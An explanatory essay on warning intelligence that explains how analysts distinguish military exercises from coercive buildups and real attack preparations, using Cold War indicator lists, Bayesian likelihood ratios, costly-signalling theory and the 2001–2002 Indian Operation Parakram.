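# Indicators that separate military exercises from real preparations for attack

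## What warning indicators are and why exercises look like attacks

Analysts in warning intelligence try to tell their government, early enough to be useful, that another state is preparing to attack. In quiet times they list the steps an adversary would have to take, or very probably would take, before going to war, such as stocking ammunition near the front, calling up reservists, requisitioning trucks, and moving civilians away from the border. Then they watch for those steps. But armies also do much of this for practice. For a big exercise, they load tanks onto trains and fill headquarters with officers, and an outsider who sees only this activity cannot easily tell whether a war or an exercise is about to begin.

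Lists of warning indicators seem to be a product of the early Cold War. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) dates the first ones to about 1948. Pearl Harbor had already shown American officials that a war could start without a declaration, and Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* (1987) names the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949 as the main spur to organised work. Early in the Korean War, Canada's intelligence committee wanted a system like the American "check lists" but had to settle for a series of papers titled "Imminence of War", according to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*. The British cut one early American list from 112 items to 81.

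An indicator is an action, listed in advance, that an adversary might take if it were preparing to attack. An indication is an observed occurrence of an indicator. Ramsey and Boerner give a Cold War example in *A Study in Indications Methodology*. Active reconnaissance by aircraft, submarines or ships was an indicator. When a Soviet Tu-95 bomber flew over the American aircraft carrier Constellation, analysts had an indication.

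### The list of 123

The United States set up an institution to apply this method. Within weeks of North Korea's attack on South Korea in June 1950, an interagency group, soon named the Watch Committee, began meeting weekly to judge whether new hostilities were coming. It lasted 25 years, and for most of that time it had a full-time research staff, the National Indications Center. Patton explains in *The Monitoring of War Indicators* that a separate staff was needed because neither long-range estimates nor daily reporting of events served this purpose well. Daily reporting favours the newest information, but preparations for war can go back months, and the report that reveals them may be an old one that nobody understood at the time.

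The Center's revised list had 123 entries, each describing something that the Soviet Union, China or one of their allies might do before starting a war. Ramsey and Boerner describe three sectors, and their sample items include the following.

| Sector | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental strike forces | 28 | Long-range bombers and tanker aircraft move to forward bases; submarine bases step up maintenance |
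| General military activity | 62 | Commanders cancel leave; combat units receive specially controlled weapons; armies hold abnormally large maneuvers |
| Civilian activity | 33 | Officials and technical staff leave the cities; shelter building spreads; Soviet scientists cancel visits abroad |

Indicator lists include civilian items alongside the bombers because civilian preparations can suggest what kind of war a country expects. Davis's *A Watchman for All Seasons* imagines a large country threatening a small neighbour that has a defence pact with the United States. The military analyst counts the units exercising near the border. The warning analyst also wants to know whether anyone in the large country's capital is crating up art treasures and moving them out of town. The neighbour has no heavy bombers or missiles that could reach that capital, so if the art is leaving, somebody in the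 capital may expect a war with a stronger opponent.

According to Grabo, the people who compiled indicator lists drew on general logic, the adversary's military doctrine, and its behaviour in the last real crisis. Logic gives a few indicators, because any attacker has to supply its troops, move or at least alert them, and give the order. Doctrine and past behaviour provide the rest. But a major crisis may produce only a small fraction of the actions on a long list, and even the best collection system will detect only some of those. Grabo writes that ticking off items on a list has never produced a warning and never will.

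### Why a drill resembles an attack

The Center's list rightly includes abnormally large maneuvers as a possible sign of war. No commander would choose to attack with troops who had not trained for the job, so exercises usually precede real operations. Grabo notes that the North Vietnamese army held detailed rehearsals on sand tables before it struck particular targets in South Vietnam and Laos. A serious exercise is useful because it moves the divisions that would fight, under the headquarters that would command them, through part of the plan they would carry out. The more realistic the exercise is, the harder it is for an outside observer to distinguish it from preparations for an attack.

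Indicator lists have puzzled their users because both an unusually high level of exercises and a near halt to exercises can appear as warning signs. Grabo assigns the two to different stages. Intensive training for a specific operation may come weeks, months or years before an attack, and may show only a wish to be ready. In the last weeks, a sudden end to routine training is usually the better sign. Missile crews do not travel to remote test ranges when their commanders expect a war, and units in the field return to their home stations. A report that things look quiet can therefore be badly misleading.

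An exercise already in progress is slight evidence against an attack in the short term, since it ties up troops and supplies that would otherwise be free to fight. The dangerous period is the buildup before the exercise begins. Analysts can sometimes tell an exercise from attack preparations by its location, because many exercises take place well back from the line where an attacking force would have to gather. Location doesn't help when the exercise area and the attack area coincide.

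Repeated exercises make real preparations harder to recognise. In the year before June 1950, American intelligence gave repeated warnings about North Korea's capabilities and intentions. Davis asks how anyone could have recognised that month's activity as preparation for an invasion, when similar activity had always turned out to be preparation for maneuvers. What counts as normal also changes. Before the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Soviet navy did not keep a surface squadron in the Mediterranean year-round. A few years later the squadron was always there, so its presence was of little use as a warning indicator.

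Exercises can resemble attack preparations even when nobody intends to deceive. An adversary can also stage a cover exercise, which it announces to explain away its preparations for attack. Grabo counts relabelling deployments as exercises among the simplest ruses that can work, and the Soviet Union did this before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

### Grabo's rule

Because drills and attacks share so many features, the analyst needs the features that distinguish them. Grabo's rule is that preparations for hostilities, because they are real, will include "activities rarely if ever observed in peacetime".

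Army Intelligence recruited Cynthia Grabo from the University of Chicago soon after Pearl Harbor. She started as an analyst on Latin America, moved to the Soviet branch in 1949, and served the Watch Committee as a senior researcher and writer from its first year to its last. She retired in December 1979. Her guidance dates from the early 1970s, when the Defense Intelligence Agency printed her classified *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* in three volumes, the second of which is Grabo (1972). *Anticipating Surprise* is the condensed public version. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, still ranks the handbook as the most comprehensive work on the nature of warning and says the field has yet to agree on what "warning" means.

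A war plan has many parts. Exercises and mobilization drills rehearse some of them, often on a small scale, as when staffs play out a campaign from their command posts while the troops stay in barracks. A state almost never rehearses every part at full scale. A state that means to fight must therefore do things its drills have left out, and those are the signs to look for. Grabo's examples include laying mines in the sea approaches, switching military commands from peacetime to wartime organisation, and assigning interpreters and prisoner-interrogation teams to front-line units, which have little use for them in an exercise.

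This is a good rule, but it has limits. It concerns what an attacker does, and an observer may see very little of that. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of combat troops to Cuba, along with the equipment for whole missile regiments, and no rumour of the movement inside the Soviet Union reached the West. Western analysts noticed only because the force then had to travel by sea. The rule also depends on how well the observer has recorded ordinary peacetime behaviour. Proctor reports that, for this reason, analysts following the handbook of the Defense Warning Network, the Pentagon's present warning organisation, write a "statement of normalcy" when they develop indicators.

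The more serious limit is that rare activities can have causes other than an attack, so observing them does not establish that one is coming, even if every attack involves them. Grabo also argues from experience and cases, without counting how often each activity occurred before wars and how often before drills. Turning the rule into a measurement requires a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another.

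### Exercise, coercion or attack

Military buildups have three main explanations. A buildup may be an exercise, meant to train or test forces with no plan to fight. It may be preparation for an attack. Or it may be a coercive buildup, a real deployment meant to extract concessions by threat, which may or may not end in an attack.

Warning analysts have long known about the coercive case. Davis warns of the enemy who stages "a magnificent bluff in support of a major political move". Ramsey and Boerner compared indicators against seven hypotheses, ranging from premeditated surprise attack to the suppression of an internal conflict. One was a diplomatic crisis with no military intent, but none was an exercise. The study was meant to distinguish hostile actions from one another, so its chart had no column for the possibility that no hostile action was under way.

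Coercion is harder than an exercise to distinguish from preparations for attack. A threat works better when the force behind it could really fight, so a government that wants concessions has reason to issue live ammunition and call up reserves. Observing those steps may rule out an exercise without showing whether the government will attack. The government itself may not have decided, since it may intend to attack only if the other side refuses its terms.

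Grabo argues that if the threatened country gives in, or a mediator finds a settlement, the outcome does not refute a judgment that the stronger side was ready to use force. Her example is October 1962, when the United States did not need to attack the Soviet missile bases in Cuba because Moscow, expecting an attack, agreed to remove the missiles. That seems right about 1962, but her argument also makes it very hard to judge whether a warning followed by a settlement was correct. An analyst who predicted an attack can always say that the concessions prevented it, and sometimes this will be true.

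A state can also build up its forces because it fears attack. Grabo would treat a large force, especially a large ground force, as probably offensive once it exceeds what the defence of the area could reasonably need. Air defences and civil defence measures mean little on their own, because a state that fears attack and an aggressor that expects retaliation will both want them. To interpret them, she considers whether offensive forces are growing at the same time.

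### False alarms and misses

Warning can fail through a false alarm, which is a warning with no attack after it, or a miss, which is an attack with no accepted warning before it. An attack still counts as a miss if analysts predicted it but no one believed them. Grabo recalls a meeting at which someone pointed out that analysts using indicators had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention that followed. A newcomer replied that they couldn't have done a very good job, because no one believed them. The newcomer had a point, though Grabo tells the story as a joke, because a government that disbelieves a warning is no better prepared than one that never received it.

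Guarding against false alarms tends to make late warnings more likely, and vice versa. A service that sounds the alarm at every large exercise will be wrong nearly every time, and one that waits for certainty will warn late. How often a service is right is a poor measure of how good it is. Grabo estimates that things are fairly normal about 95 percent of the time, so an office that received no information could report "no unusual activity" every morning and usually be right, but it would miss an attack.

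Some warnings that seem to be false alarms were accurate when they were issued. In the first months of the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. A senior informant in German military intelligence told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin the planned dates and each change. Grabo writes that each report was valid when the informant gave it, but each postponement made the next report harder to believe. According to Davis, when the deputy chief of Dutch intelligence received the last warning, he telephoned the German military attaché for reassurance. The attaché's wife reassured him, and he went home. German troops crossed the border a few hours later, on 10 May 1940. Neither the Dutch nor the French had alerted their forces.

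The number of false alarms a government should tolerate depends on how it would respond to a warning. Grabo thinks that an estimate in early December 1941 of even a 10 percent chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have been enough to get the fleet dispersed. Moving ships costs little, but mobilizing an army is expensive, alarms the public, and may provoke an adversary who had not yet decided to attack into striking first.

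## How to measure whether an indicator discriminates

An estimate like the 10 percent that Grabo imagines for Pearl Harbor depends on two judgments: how often attacks follow activity of a given kind, regardless of any particular indicator (the base rate), and how much the indicator should change that figure. Bayes' rule combines the two, and CIA analysts spent about a decade trying it out to estimate the chances of war.

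### The likelihood ratio

The CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction* (1967), illustrates the likelihood ratio with two boxes of poker chips. One box is 60 percent red and 40 percent blue, and the other is 40 percent red and 60 percent blue. A gambler gets one of the boxes without knowing which, and draws a red chip. The chance of that is 0.6 with the first box and 0.4 with the second, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, then gives the new odds:

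revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The gambler began at even odds, and now the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of the mostly red box. If the gambler puts each chip back before drawing again, every further red chip multiplies the odds by 1.5 and every blue chip divides them by 1.5. After 12 red chips and 8 blue ones in total, the odds are slightly better than 5 to 1. After 56 red and 44 blue, they are well over 100 to 1, even though each chip is weak evidence on its own.

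Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972) gives an example in which foreign troops deploy to a border, and an analyst judges this twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not. The ratio of the two likelihoods is 2, so the odds of war double. If the deployment were equally likely either way, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change, even if the deployment looked alarming.

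### An invented example

Suppose a country masses troops near a neighbour's border. Based on past buildups, analysts start with a 90 percent chance that this is an exercise, 8 percent that it is a coercive buildup and 2 percent that it is preparation for attack. All the numbers in this example are invented. The analysts watch for field hospitals and stocks of blood. Reports about Russian forces near Ukraine in January 2022 mentioned blood supplies.

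| | Exercise | Coercive buildup | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Chance that field hospitals appear | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Chance that blood stocks appear | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| After field hospitals alone | 80% | 14% | 6% |
| After blood stocks alone | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| After both, if independent | 16% | 35% | 50% |
| After confirmed absence of blood | 93% | 6% | 0.2% |

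With three explanations, the analyst multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observation under that explanation, then divides each product by their total. For blood, the products are 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018 for an exercise, 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.020 for coercion and 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 for attack. They add up to 0.056, so exercise and attack each have a probability of about 32 percent.

In this example, field hospitals appear before nearly every attack, but they also appear in three out of ten exercises, and exercises are far more common than attacks. Seeing field hospitals therefore raises the chance of attack only to about 6 percent. Blood supplies appear before slightly fewer attacks but are much better evidence, because they hardly ever appear in exercises. The likelihood ratio for attack against exercise is about 3 for field hospitals and 45 for blood supplies. Since the starting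 odds are 45 to 1 against attack, seeing blood supplies makes an attack and an exercise equally likely.

The blood indicator is much worse at separating attack from coercion, with a ratio of only 3.6. Suppose the same report arrives in the middle of a crisis, when analysts already put exercise at 50 percent, coercion at 40 and attack at 10. The report lowers exercise to 5 percent and raises coercion to 50 and attack to 45. The analysts can now be fairly sure that they are not watching an exercise, but they still can't tell whether the troops will cross the border.

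Zlotnick gives the example of a big power threatening a small neighbour, where the analyst is weighing "invasion" against "no invasion". At first, "no invasion" covers both heavy pressure and nothing much happening. By the time the troops move, warnings and propaganda have made it almost impossible to believe that nothing much is happening. "No invasion" now means heavy pressure, which would bring troops to the border nearly as surely as an invasion would. The ratio therefore falls to about 1, just when the evidence looks most dramatic. Ramsey and Boerner got a similar result when they used their indicator weights to plot their hypotheses. A diplomatic crisis with no military intent lay close to the limited wars.

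### Linked indicators

The 50 percent figure in the table assumes that the two indicators are independent under each explanation. If the buildup is an exercise, for example, seeing a field hospital should not change the chance of finding blood. This is doubtful, since armies send blood to the places where surgeons work. If armies never stocked blood without also setting up a field hospital, the blood report would already imply the hospital, and a separate sighting of the hospital would leave the chance of attack at 32 percent. An analyst who multiplied in both ratios would count much of the same evidence twice.

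The CIA's experimenters dealt with this by merging items. Zlotnick counts successive photographs of a missile site under construction as one piece of evidence, and does the same with repeated broadcasts on one propaganda theme. A later trial used a master list of roughly independent events. Fisk gives a hypothetical example in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (1972). One analyst lists a Soviet diplomatic probe of how Washington would react to a war with China, and another lists a war-related contact between Soviet and American officials. Both entries refer to the same event, so the master list would include it only once.

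Merging may leave so few separate items that the starting odds largely decide the answer. American collection on Cuba in 1962, for example, was massive but covered comparatively few subjects.

### Evidence from absence

Confirming that there are no blood stocks cuts the chance of attack from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent, because in the example only one attack in ten goes ahead without them. Failing to detect stocks is much weaker evidence. If observers would detect existing stocks only one time in five, they would probably detect nothing whether or not an attack was being prepared, so detecting nothing lowers the chance of attack only to about 1.7 percent.

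Grabo wants analysts to separate true negative indications from a lack of information. If a field office cables "mobilization, negative", headquarters may need to know which parts of the country the office's staff covered, and whether anyone looked at a reserve depot or an induction station. She also advises against writing "we have no evidence that" when the chances of getting the evidence were poor.

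Absences are easy to overlook because reports usually describe things that happened. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes how CIA work of the mid-1970s handled this. When necessary, an item was added to the list for the likelihood, under each hypothesis, that only the listed events would occur and be seen.

### Reliability, alarm value and lead time

A likelihood ratio for blood stocks applies only if the blood is really there. A report of blood is weaker evidence, by an amount that depends on the source. Suppose an informant always reports blood when it is present, but also reports it one time in ten when there is none. In the invented example, the chance of attack after such a report is about 12 percent, compared with 32 percent after confirmed blood. The likelihood ratio for attack against exercise falls from 45 to less than 8. False reports weaken the rarest indicators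 most, because during exercises they easily outnumber true reports.

Zlotnick gives each source a separate reliability rating, based on factors such as its past record or the cloud cover in a photograph. But analysts may rate a report by whether they already believe what it implies. Before 1962, agents and refugees had made more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba, and aerial photography had confirmed none. An analyst who thought Moscow would never send strategic missiles could dismiss each new sighting as unreliable, then conclude that there was no good evidence of missiles. To avoid this, Zlotnick asks how much more likely such unconfirmed reports would be if missiles were on the way than if they were not.

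An indicator's alarm value, by contrast, depends on the consequences of the feared event. Grabo compares a 50% chance that a country will finish a road to the border within a year with a 50% chance that it will attack in that time. Only the chance of attack would urgently concern a president. A nuclear alert would frighten any government, whether or not such alerts usually come before attacks, so an indicator's alarm value is a poor guide to its likelihood ratio.

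A high ratio also doesn't guarantee useful lead time. The enemy's order to attack would be the best evidence, but a government that obtained it might have only hours to respond. A large shift of national resources towards the military is weaker evidence but may give a government months.

### Nine candidates for high ratios

Below the attack order and the attack plan, Grabo lists nine kinds of military indicator that she considers highly specific:

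- Administrative commands become operational ones, or forces change from peacetime to wartime organisation.
- Wartime headquarters or alternate command posts open on a wide scale.
- Commanders receive weapons normally under very strict control, particularly chemical or nuclear ones.
- Ships or aircraft lay mines in the sea approaches.
- Interpreters or prisoner-interrogation teams join front-line units.
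- The military practises active deception, beyond ordinary secrecy.
- Extraordinary security measures begin, such as evacuating military families or clearing civilians from the border.
- Reconnaissance increases greatly, especially over likely first targets.
- Forces suddenly adopt extraordinary camouflage or concealment.

She writes that anyone computing probabilities would find that these steps "rate very high on the scale". That is plausible for most of them when the alternative is an exercise. But her claim that such steps would never be needed for defence goes too far. A state that expects an invasion has good reason to mine its own sea approaches, open alternate command posts and move civilians away from the border. A government making a threat might also do some of these things openly.

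She offers a better test elsewhere in the book, which is to ask how rare the activity is and how often it has occurred in peacetime, "including crises which did not lead to conflict". An analyst would use those crises to fill in the coercion column of the table. An indicator that has never appeared in an exercise, but has appeared in half of all failed ultimatums, is good enough to rule out a drill but not to predict a war.

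### Early experiments with numbers

Before the CIA took up Bayes' rule, Ramsey and Boerner tried a simpler method. Five judges gave each indicator in a sample of 28 a weight from −2 to +2 for how strongly it would count for or against each of seven hypotheses. An indicator with similar weights under two hypotheses could not separate them. Some of the judges' disagreements disappeared once they agreed on what the hypotheses meant. The weights were not probabilities, and the study left out how likely each action was to occur and how likely anyone was to detect it, both of which are needed to calculate a likelihood ratio for a report.

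The case for using Bayes' rule came largely from psychology laboratories. At the University of Michigan, volunteers read invented war scenarios and judged how much more likely each event would be if war were coming than if peace were going to last. Zlotnick reports that when these ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 for war, the volunteers typically estimated 2 to 1, and when the ratios implied 19 to 1 for peace, they estimated about 6 to 1. They could weigh single items, but they shifted their overall odds far too little when combining them, a step that a machine could do for them.

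In 1967 the CIA reconstructed the months before the Cuban missile crisis, using the evidence from 1962. The calculated odds against Soviet strategic missiles being in Cuba were 10 to 1 in January and 3 to 1 in mid-September, in line with that month's official estimate. They reached even by the end of the first week of October, about a week before American aircraft photographed the missiles. The result is encouraging, but the people who chose the ratios already knew the outcome. Grabo warns that such reconstructions tend to make a method look better than it would have at the time.

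A live test followed in 1969, when border clashes had raised fears that the Soviet Union would attack China's nuclear facilities. Fisk describes how six CIA analysts estimated the chance of an attack during September, starting with figures from 20 to 85 percent. Each week they gave a new intuitive estimate and separately rated the week's events, including Moscow's failure to call up reservists. For five of the six, the probability calculated from their ratings stayed below their intuitive estimate, and no attack came. This doesn't prove much, since any method biased towards low estimates would have done as well. Fisk claims only that the method worked as an accounting system. The records showed, for instance, that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's September visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another had taken it as strong evidence against war.

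The CIA's Office of Political Research later issued regular reports of this kind on Vietnam, the Chinese border and the Middle East. In one of Schweitzer's examples, Israel's finance minister says that the country has an economy of war and scarcity. An analyst rates this statement 99 percent likely if Israel plans to attack Syria within 30 days and 80 percent likely if it does not, which raises the estimated chance of an attack from 10 percent to 12 percent. The reports correctly indicated that no war was coming in the periods they covered, but Schweitzer admits that it would be hard to know how well they could predict a war until one broke out.

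Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides, presents a later technique that replaces the numbers with verbal ratings. Analysts fill in a matrix, rating how likely each indicator is to appear under each scenario, from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely", and then discard the indicators that point to several scenarios. This is easier to use and catches the field-hospital mistake. But "highly unlikely" could mean 2 percent or 0.2 percent, and in the invented example that difference changes the chance of attack after a blood report from 32 percent to 45 percent.

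### The missing frequencies

Nobody has the frequencies needed to fill in these tables, because wars are few and unlike one another. An analyst cannot look up the share of coercive buildups that included blood supplies. Schweitzer concedes that political analysis has no objective probabilities, only educated guesses. Grabo adds that statistical treatment can make poor data seem more accurate than they are, and that analysts who dislike the result will lower their ratios. Schweitzer reports that similar manipulation occasionally happened at the CIA while the charts identified each analyst's results, and that the office largely ended it by removing the names.

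The Bayesians fairly answered that analysts who refuse to write down a number are still guessing, and that their disagreements are harder to find. Zlotnick also proposes running several sets of figures to see whether the conclusion survives. If blood supplies appeared in 10 percent of exercises instead of 2 percent, the report in the invented example would raise the chance of attack to about 14 percent. If they appeared in only half a percent, the chance would be about 42 percent. Analysts should not present either figure to a minister as a measurement. Still, the chance of attack rises at least sevenfold in every run, which may be enough to justify sending someone to check the blood report.

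Analysts can also replace some of the guesses with counts. Schweitzer describes photo interpreters who used Bayes' rule to identify military units from their visible equipment. They began with experts' guesses about how often a given type of unit would show, say, ten tanks, and later supplemented these with a study of known units. Exercises are common enough to study in the same way, if someone records which ones included blood supplies, mines or language interpreters. Attacks and coercive buildups are much rarer, so analysts will probably always have better data for ruling out an exercise than for telling a coercive buildup from preparations for an attack.

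## Why costly, perishable and irreversible preparations carry the most weight

Analysts who lack counts of past exercises, bluffs and attacks can still ask what a government would gain from a particular step. An army that only wants to train has little reason to take trucks and drivers off the farms in the middle of the harvest. If it takes them anyway, it probably wants something that training can't supply. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

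- A government takes a step only if it expects the benefit to exceed the cost.
- Some preparations for war cost more than they are worth as training.
- Those preparations also cost more than they are worth as a bluff.
- An attack would repay the cost, and nothing else would.

If these premises are all true, a government that makes such preparations means to attack. It is fairly safe to claim that governments would not make them just for training, but much less safe to claim that they would not make them to bluff. The last premise also leaves out governments that prepare because they expect to be attacked themselves.

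Grabo makes this argument more cautiously. A government can threaten cheaply by running a propaganda campaign, putting forces on alert or moving a few regiments. But calling up half a million reservists for extended duty, moving major ground units hundreds of miles or starting a crash programme to build landing craft takes money from taxpayers and goods from consumers. She calls such steps "hard indications of national priorities" and argues that governments rarely take them for show because "there are cheaper ways to bluff". She concludes only that the leaders have made important decisions and that the issue matters to them, since they may be preparing to defend themselves or may expect a war they do not want.

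Her main example is Czechoslovakia in 1968. She concedes that analysts could have explained the Soviet divisions around the country, with some difficulty, as only a way to pressure its government. The supply effort behind them was harder to explain because, in her view, only an invasion required it. Yet she says that logistics most influenced analysts who already thought an invasion likely, while others saw the same buildup and still took it for pressure.

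### Cost, perishability and irreversibility

A costly preparation uses up money, readiness or civilian output that a drill would not justify. In 1968, for example, the Soviet army took trucks and their drivers from civilian work at the height of the harvest and used them to shuttle supplies to forward bases. The army could reverse this step, and it released the transport units that autumn. The step was not perishable either, because the trucks could carry supplies as well in October as in July.

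A perishable preparation soon loses its value if the army doesn't use it. Attackers often move their units to the start line under cover of darkness and attack near dawn. The move costs little, and the units can drive back. But the move loses much of its value once the sun rises and the defender sees them.

A preparation is irreversible if a government cannot undo it, or can undo it only at a loss. In early December 1941, Japan's embassy in Washington burned most of its codes on orders from Tokyo. Burning paper costs little, and keeping codes out of enemy hands has a lasting benefit, but nobody can restore a burned code book. The order suggested that Tokyo expected a break with the United States, though it did not show where Japan would strike.

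Some alarming steps have none of these properties. On 9 May 1968, according to a report that Grabo mentions, one Soviet regiment near Czechoslovakia received its basic load of ammunition (the standard supply that troops take into combat), but the army then took it back. The invasion came more than three months later.

That episode also shows why analysts find it hard to judge timing. Early indicator lists sorted preparations into long-range, intermediate and short-range, on the theory that some steps come years before a war and others only days before. Most lists later dropped these categories because steps expected at the last minute could come months early, and in a sudden crisis every step could happen within a few days.

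Perishability is a better guide to timing because it depends on how long a preparation stays useful, regardless of the order of the steps. Refrigerated blood keeps for about six weeks, so a government that has stocked it must use, replace or discard it. Laws can set similar deadlines, as when a country's service law lets the army hold recalled reservists for only three months in peacetime. Grabo suggests that an army that keeps them longer may be acting under a secret wartime decree.

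Perishable preparations point to a window for an attack rather than a date. Grabo cites a count of 162 operations with a planned starting day. About 51 percent began on schedule, 44 percent were late and 5 percent were early, and the delays were usually caused by weather or administrative problems. Bad weather made the Germans postpone their 1916 offensive at Verdun nine times. A government can also renew perishable preparations, but to look ready for ten months it would have to replace its stored blood about seven times. Perishability therefore makes a long bluff expensive but does little to discourage a two-week one.

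### Why a coercer would pay

Words alone don't make a threat believable, because a government that doesn't intend to fight could use the same words. A government that means its threat therefore has reason to take steps that a bluffer would find too expensive or too dangerous, and those steps carry the most weight with warning analysts.

Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) summarises the distinction between signals and indices that the political scientist Robert Jervis drew in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Signals do not change the distribution of power, while indices are evidence that a government cannot manipulate or would find too costly to manipulate. A diplomat's warning is a signal, because anyone can issue one. Half a million soldiers at the border are much closer to an index. But what counts as too costly depends on the prize, so a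 government that badly wants a concession may be willing to bear the cost of a very convincing index.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops, or tie hands by creating a penalty for backing down later, for example by issuing a public threat that voters would punish the leader for abandoning. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who was looking in the 1950s for ways to make American security commitments believable. An irreversible preparation can also tie hands if it makes withdrawal more painful.

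In Fearon's model, leaders can show resolve by sinking costs, which means spending up front on measures such as mobilization, or by tying their hands, which means creating a penalty for backing down later. They never bluff with either method, so a leader who has used one and then meets resistance will fight. Tying hands gets leaders better results on average, but it also creates a greater risk of war. If real governments behaved like this, a costly mobilization would be good evidence that they would fight if their demands were refused. Analysts would still need to know whether the other side was going to refuse.

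Experiments suggest that costly signals make threats more believable. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, and found that both tied hands and sunk costs affected how they judged a country's resolve. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* tested these two mechanisms and two others, and found that each could increase credibility when the costs were high. A survey differs greatly from a real crisis, but these results give a coercer some reason to choose the expensive option that Grabo thinks a bluffer would avoid.

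Slantchev argues that mobilization doesn't fit neatly into either of Fearon's categories. It costs money whatever happens next, but it also improves the army's chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. He doubts that states have many ways to sink costs without also improving their chance of winning, and suggests that exercises far from the likely war zone might be one. Such an exercise could be expensive and still be weak evidence of a coming attack. Spending is stronger evidence when it improves the army's ability to fight in the likely war zone.

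In his model, a challenger wants territory that a defender holds. The defender mobilizes first, then the challenger, and if the defender neither gives in nor strikes first, the challenger must either attack or withdraw. When striking first brings no advantage, the challenger's chance of winning is:

challenger's forces ÷ (challenger's forces + defender's forces)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the territory is worth 80 to the challenger, that fighting would cost the challenger 30, and that the defender has spent 20 mobilizing forces.

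| | Challenger spends 10 | Challenger spends 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 33% | 60% |
| Expected gain from attacking, after the cost of fighting | −3 | +18 |
| Choice if the defender refuses | Withdraw | Attack |
| Final result if the defender refuses | −10 | −12 |
| Final result if the defender gives in | +70 | +50 |

The challenger that spends 10 is bluffing. The one that spends 30 will attack if the defender refuses, because once it has spent the 30, withdrawing would leave it at −30 and fighting would leave it at −12. It still doesn't want a war. If it knew that the defender would refuse, it would do better to stay at home and end up at 0. It mobilizes because the defender might give in, and a chance of about one in five is enough to make the gamble worthwhile.

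In this example, the expensive mobilization is good evidence of what the challenger will do if the defender refuses. But the challenger was hoping for a concession, so the mobilization does little to show that it had already decided on war.

Two of Slantchev's general results are awkward for warning analysts. Bluffing can be a sensible strategy in his model, unlike in Fearon's, and peace may involve larger mobilizations than war. This could happen, for example, if a very large buildup persuades the other side to concede, while a smaller one leaves both sides willing to fight. Grabo, by contrast, holds that the greater a state's buildup relative to its opponent's, the more likely it is to attack. She calls it "the death of warning" to argue that an adversary would not do so much unless it was bluffing. She is right that nobody should take a huge buildup as reassuring. But a formal model cannot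 show how often large buildups end in settlements, and neither can her cases, most of which come from crises that ended in war.

Expense may also not matter much to governments in a crisis. In an earlier article that Slantchev quotes, Fearon wrote that the financial costs of mobilization "rarely seem the principal concern of leaders". If so, high spending is weaker evidence than Grabo suggests, and analysts should give more weight to what the money bought and how hard the step would be to undo.

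### Operation Parakram

India's mobilization against Pakistan in 2001 and 2002 is a hard test for the argument. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in New Delhi on 13 December 2001, the Indian government blamed militant groups based in Pakistan and ordered Operation Parakram, its largest mobilization since the two countries' war of 1971. About half a million Indian troops took up positions along the border, and many stayed for ten months.

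Army engineers laid probably more than a million mines along much of the frontier, in one of the world's largest mine-laying efforts in years. By the usual count, almost 800 Indian soldiers died during the operation, many in accidents with mines, munitions and vehicles. Most estimates of the cost to India are well over a billion dollars. India did not attack, and in October 2002 the government announced that it would pull the troops back.

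The operation was very expensive, and much of it was perishable, because soldiers and vehicles wear out when an army keeps them ready for battle through a desert summer. Some of it was also irreversible, since people died and the mines took years to clear. Observers in January 2002 could correctly say that this was not a drill, but predicting an Indian invasion on that basis would have been wrong about the outcome, though possibly not about the government's intentions.

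India did obtain concessions. On 12 January 2002, Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, announced a ban on two of the militant groups that India blamed. The crisis flared again in May, after militants killed more than 30 people at Kaluchak in Jammu, many of them soldiers' relatives. In June, Musharraf assured an American envoy that he would permanently stop militants from crossing into Indian-controlled Kashmir. He did not hand over the 20 wanted men India had named.

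This mixed result makes the case hard to use against either theory. Fearon could say that India would have fought if Pakistan had refused everything. Slantchev's model allows for both a bluff and a government that would have attacked if it had received a little less. But Parakram does undermine the premise that no government would mobilize at such expense merely to coerce. An analyst assigning likelihoods can no longer put the chance of a costly mobilization during a coercive buildup near zero, though one case isn't enough to estimate it. The opposite error is just as possible. In July 1990, many officials took Iraq's buildup on the Kuwaiti border for coercion, but Iraq then invaded.

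The operation also shows how a slow, costly preparation can lose a perishable advantage. India's main attacking formations, its strike corps, took about three weeks to reach the border. By then Pakistan had moved its own forces and Musharraf had made his January speech, so India had lost the surprise that would have made its army's position most useful.

Grabo asks five questions that cover motive as well as preparation: are the leaders committed to the goal, could force achieve it, do they have enough force, have their political options run out, and is the risk tolerable? If two or three of the answers are no, she expects the chance of military action to drop drastically. India's leaders were plainly committed. But it was doubtful that an invasion could stop militant attacks, American diplomacy was still producing concessions, and Pakistan had nuclear weapons. These answers made war look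 much less likely than the size of the mobilization did. Still, the answers are judgments, and Grabo admits that leaders sometimes attack despite terrible risks.

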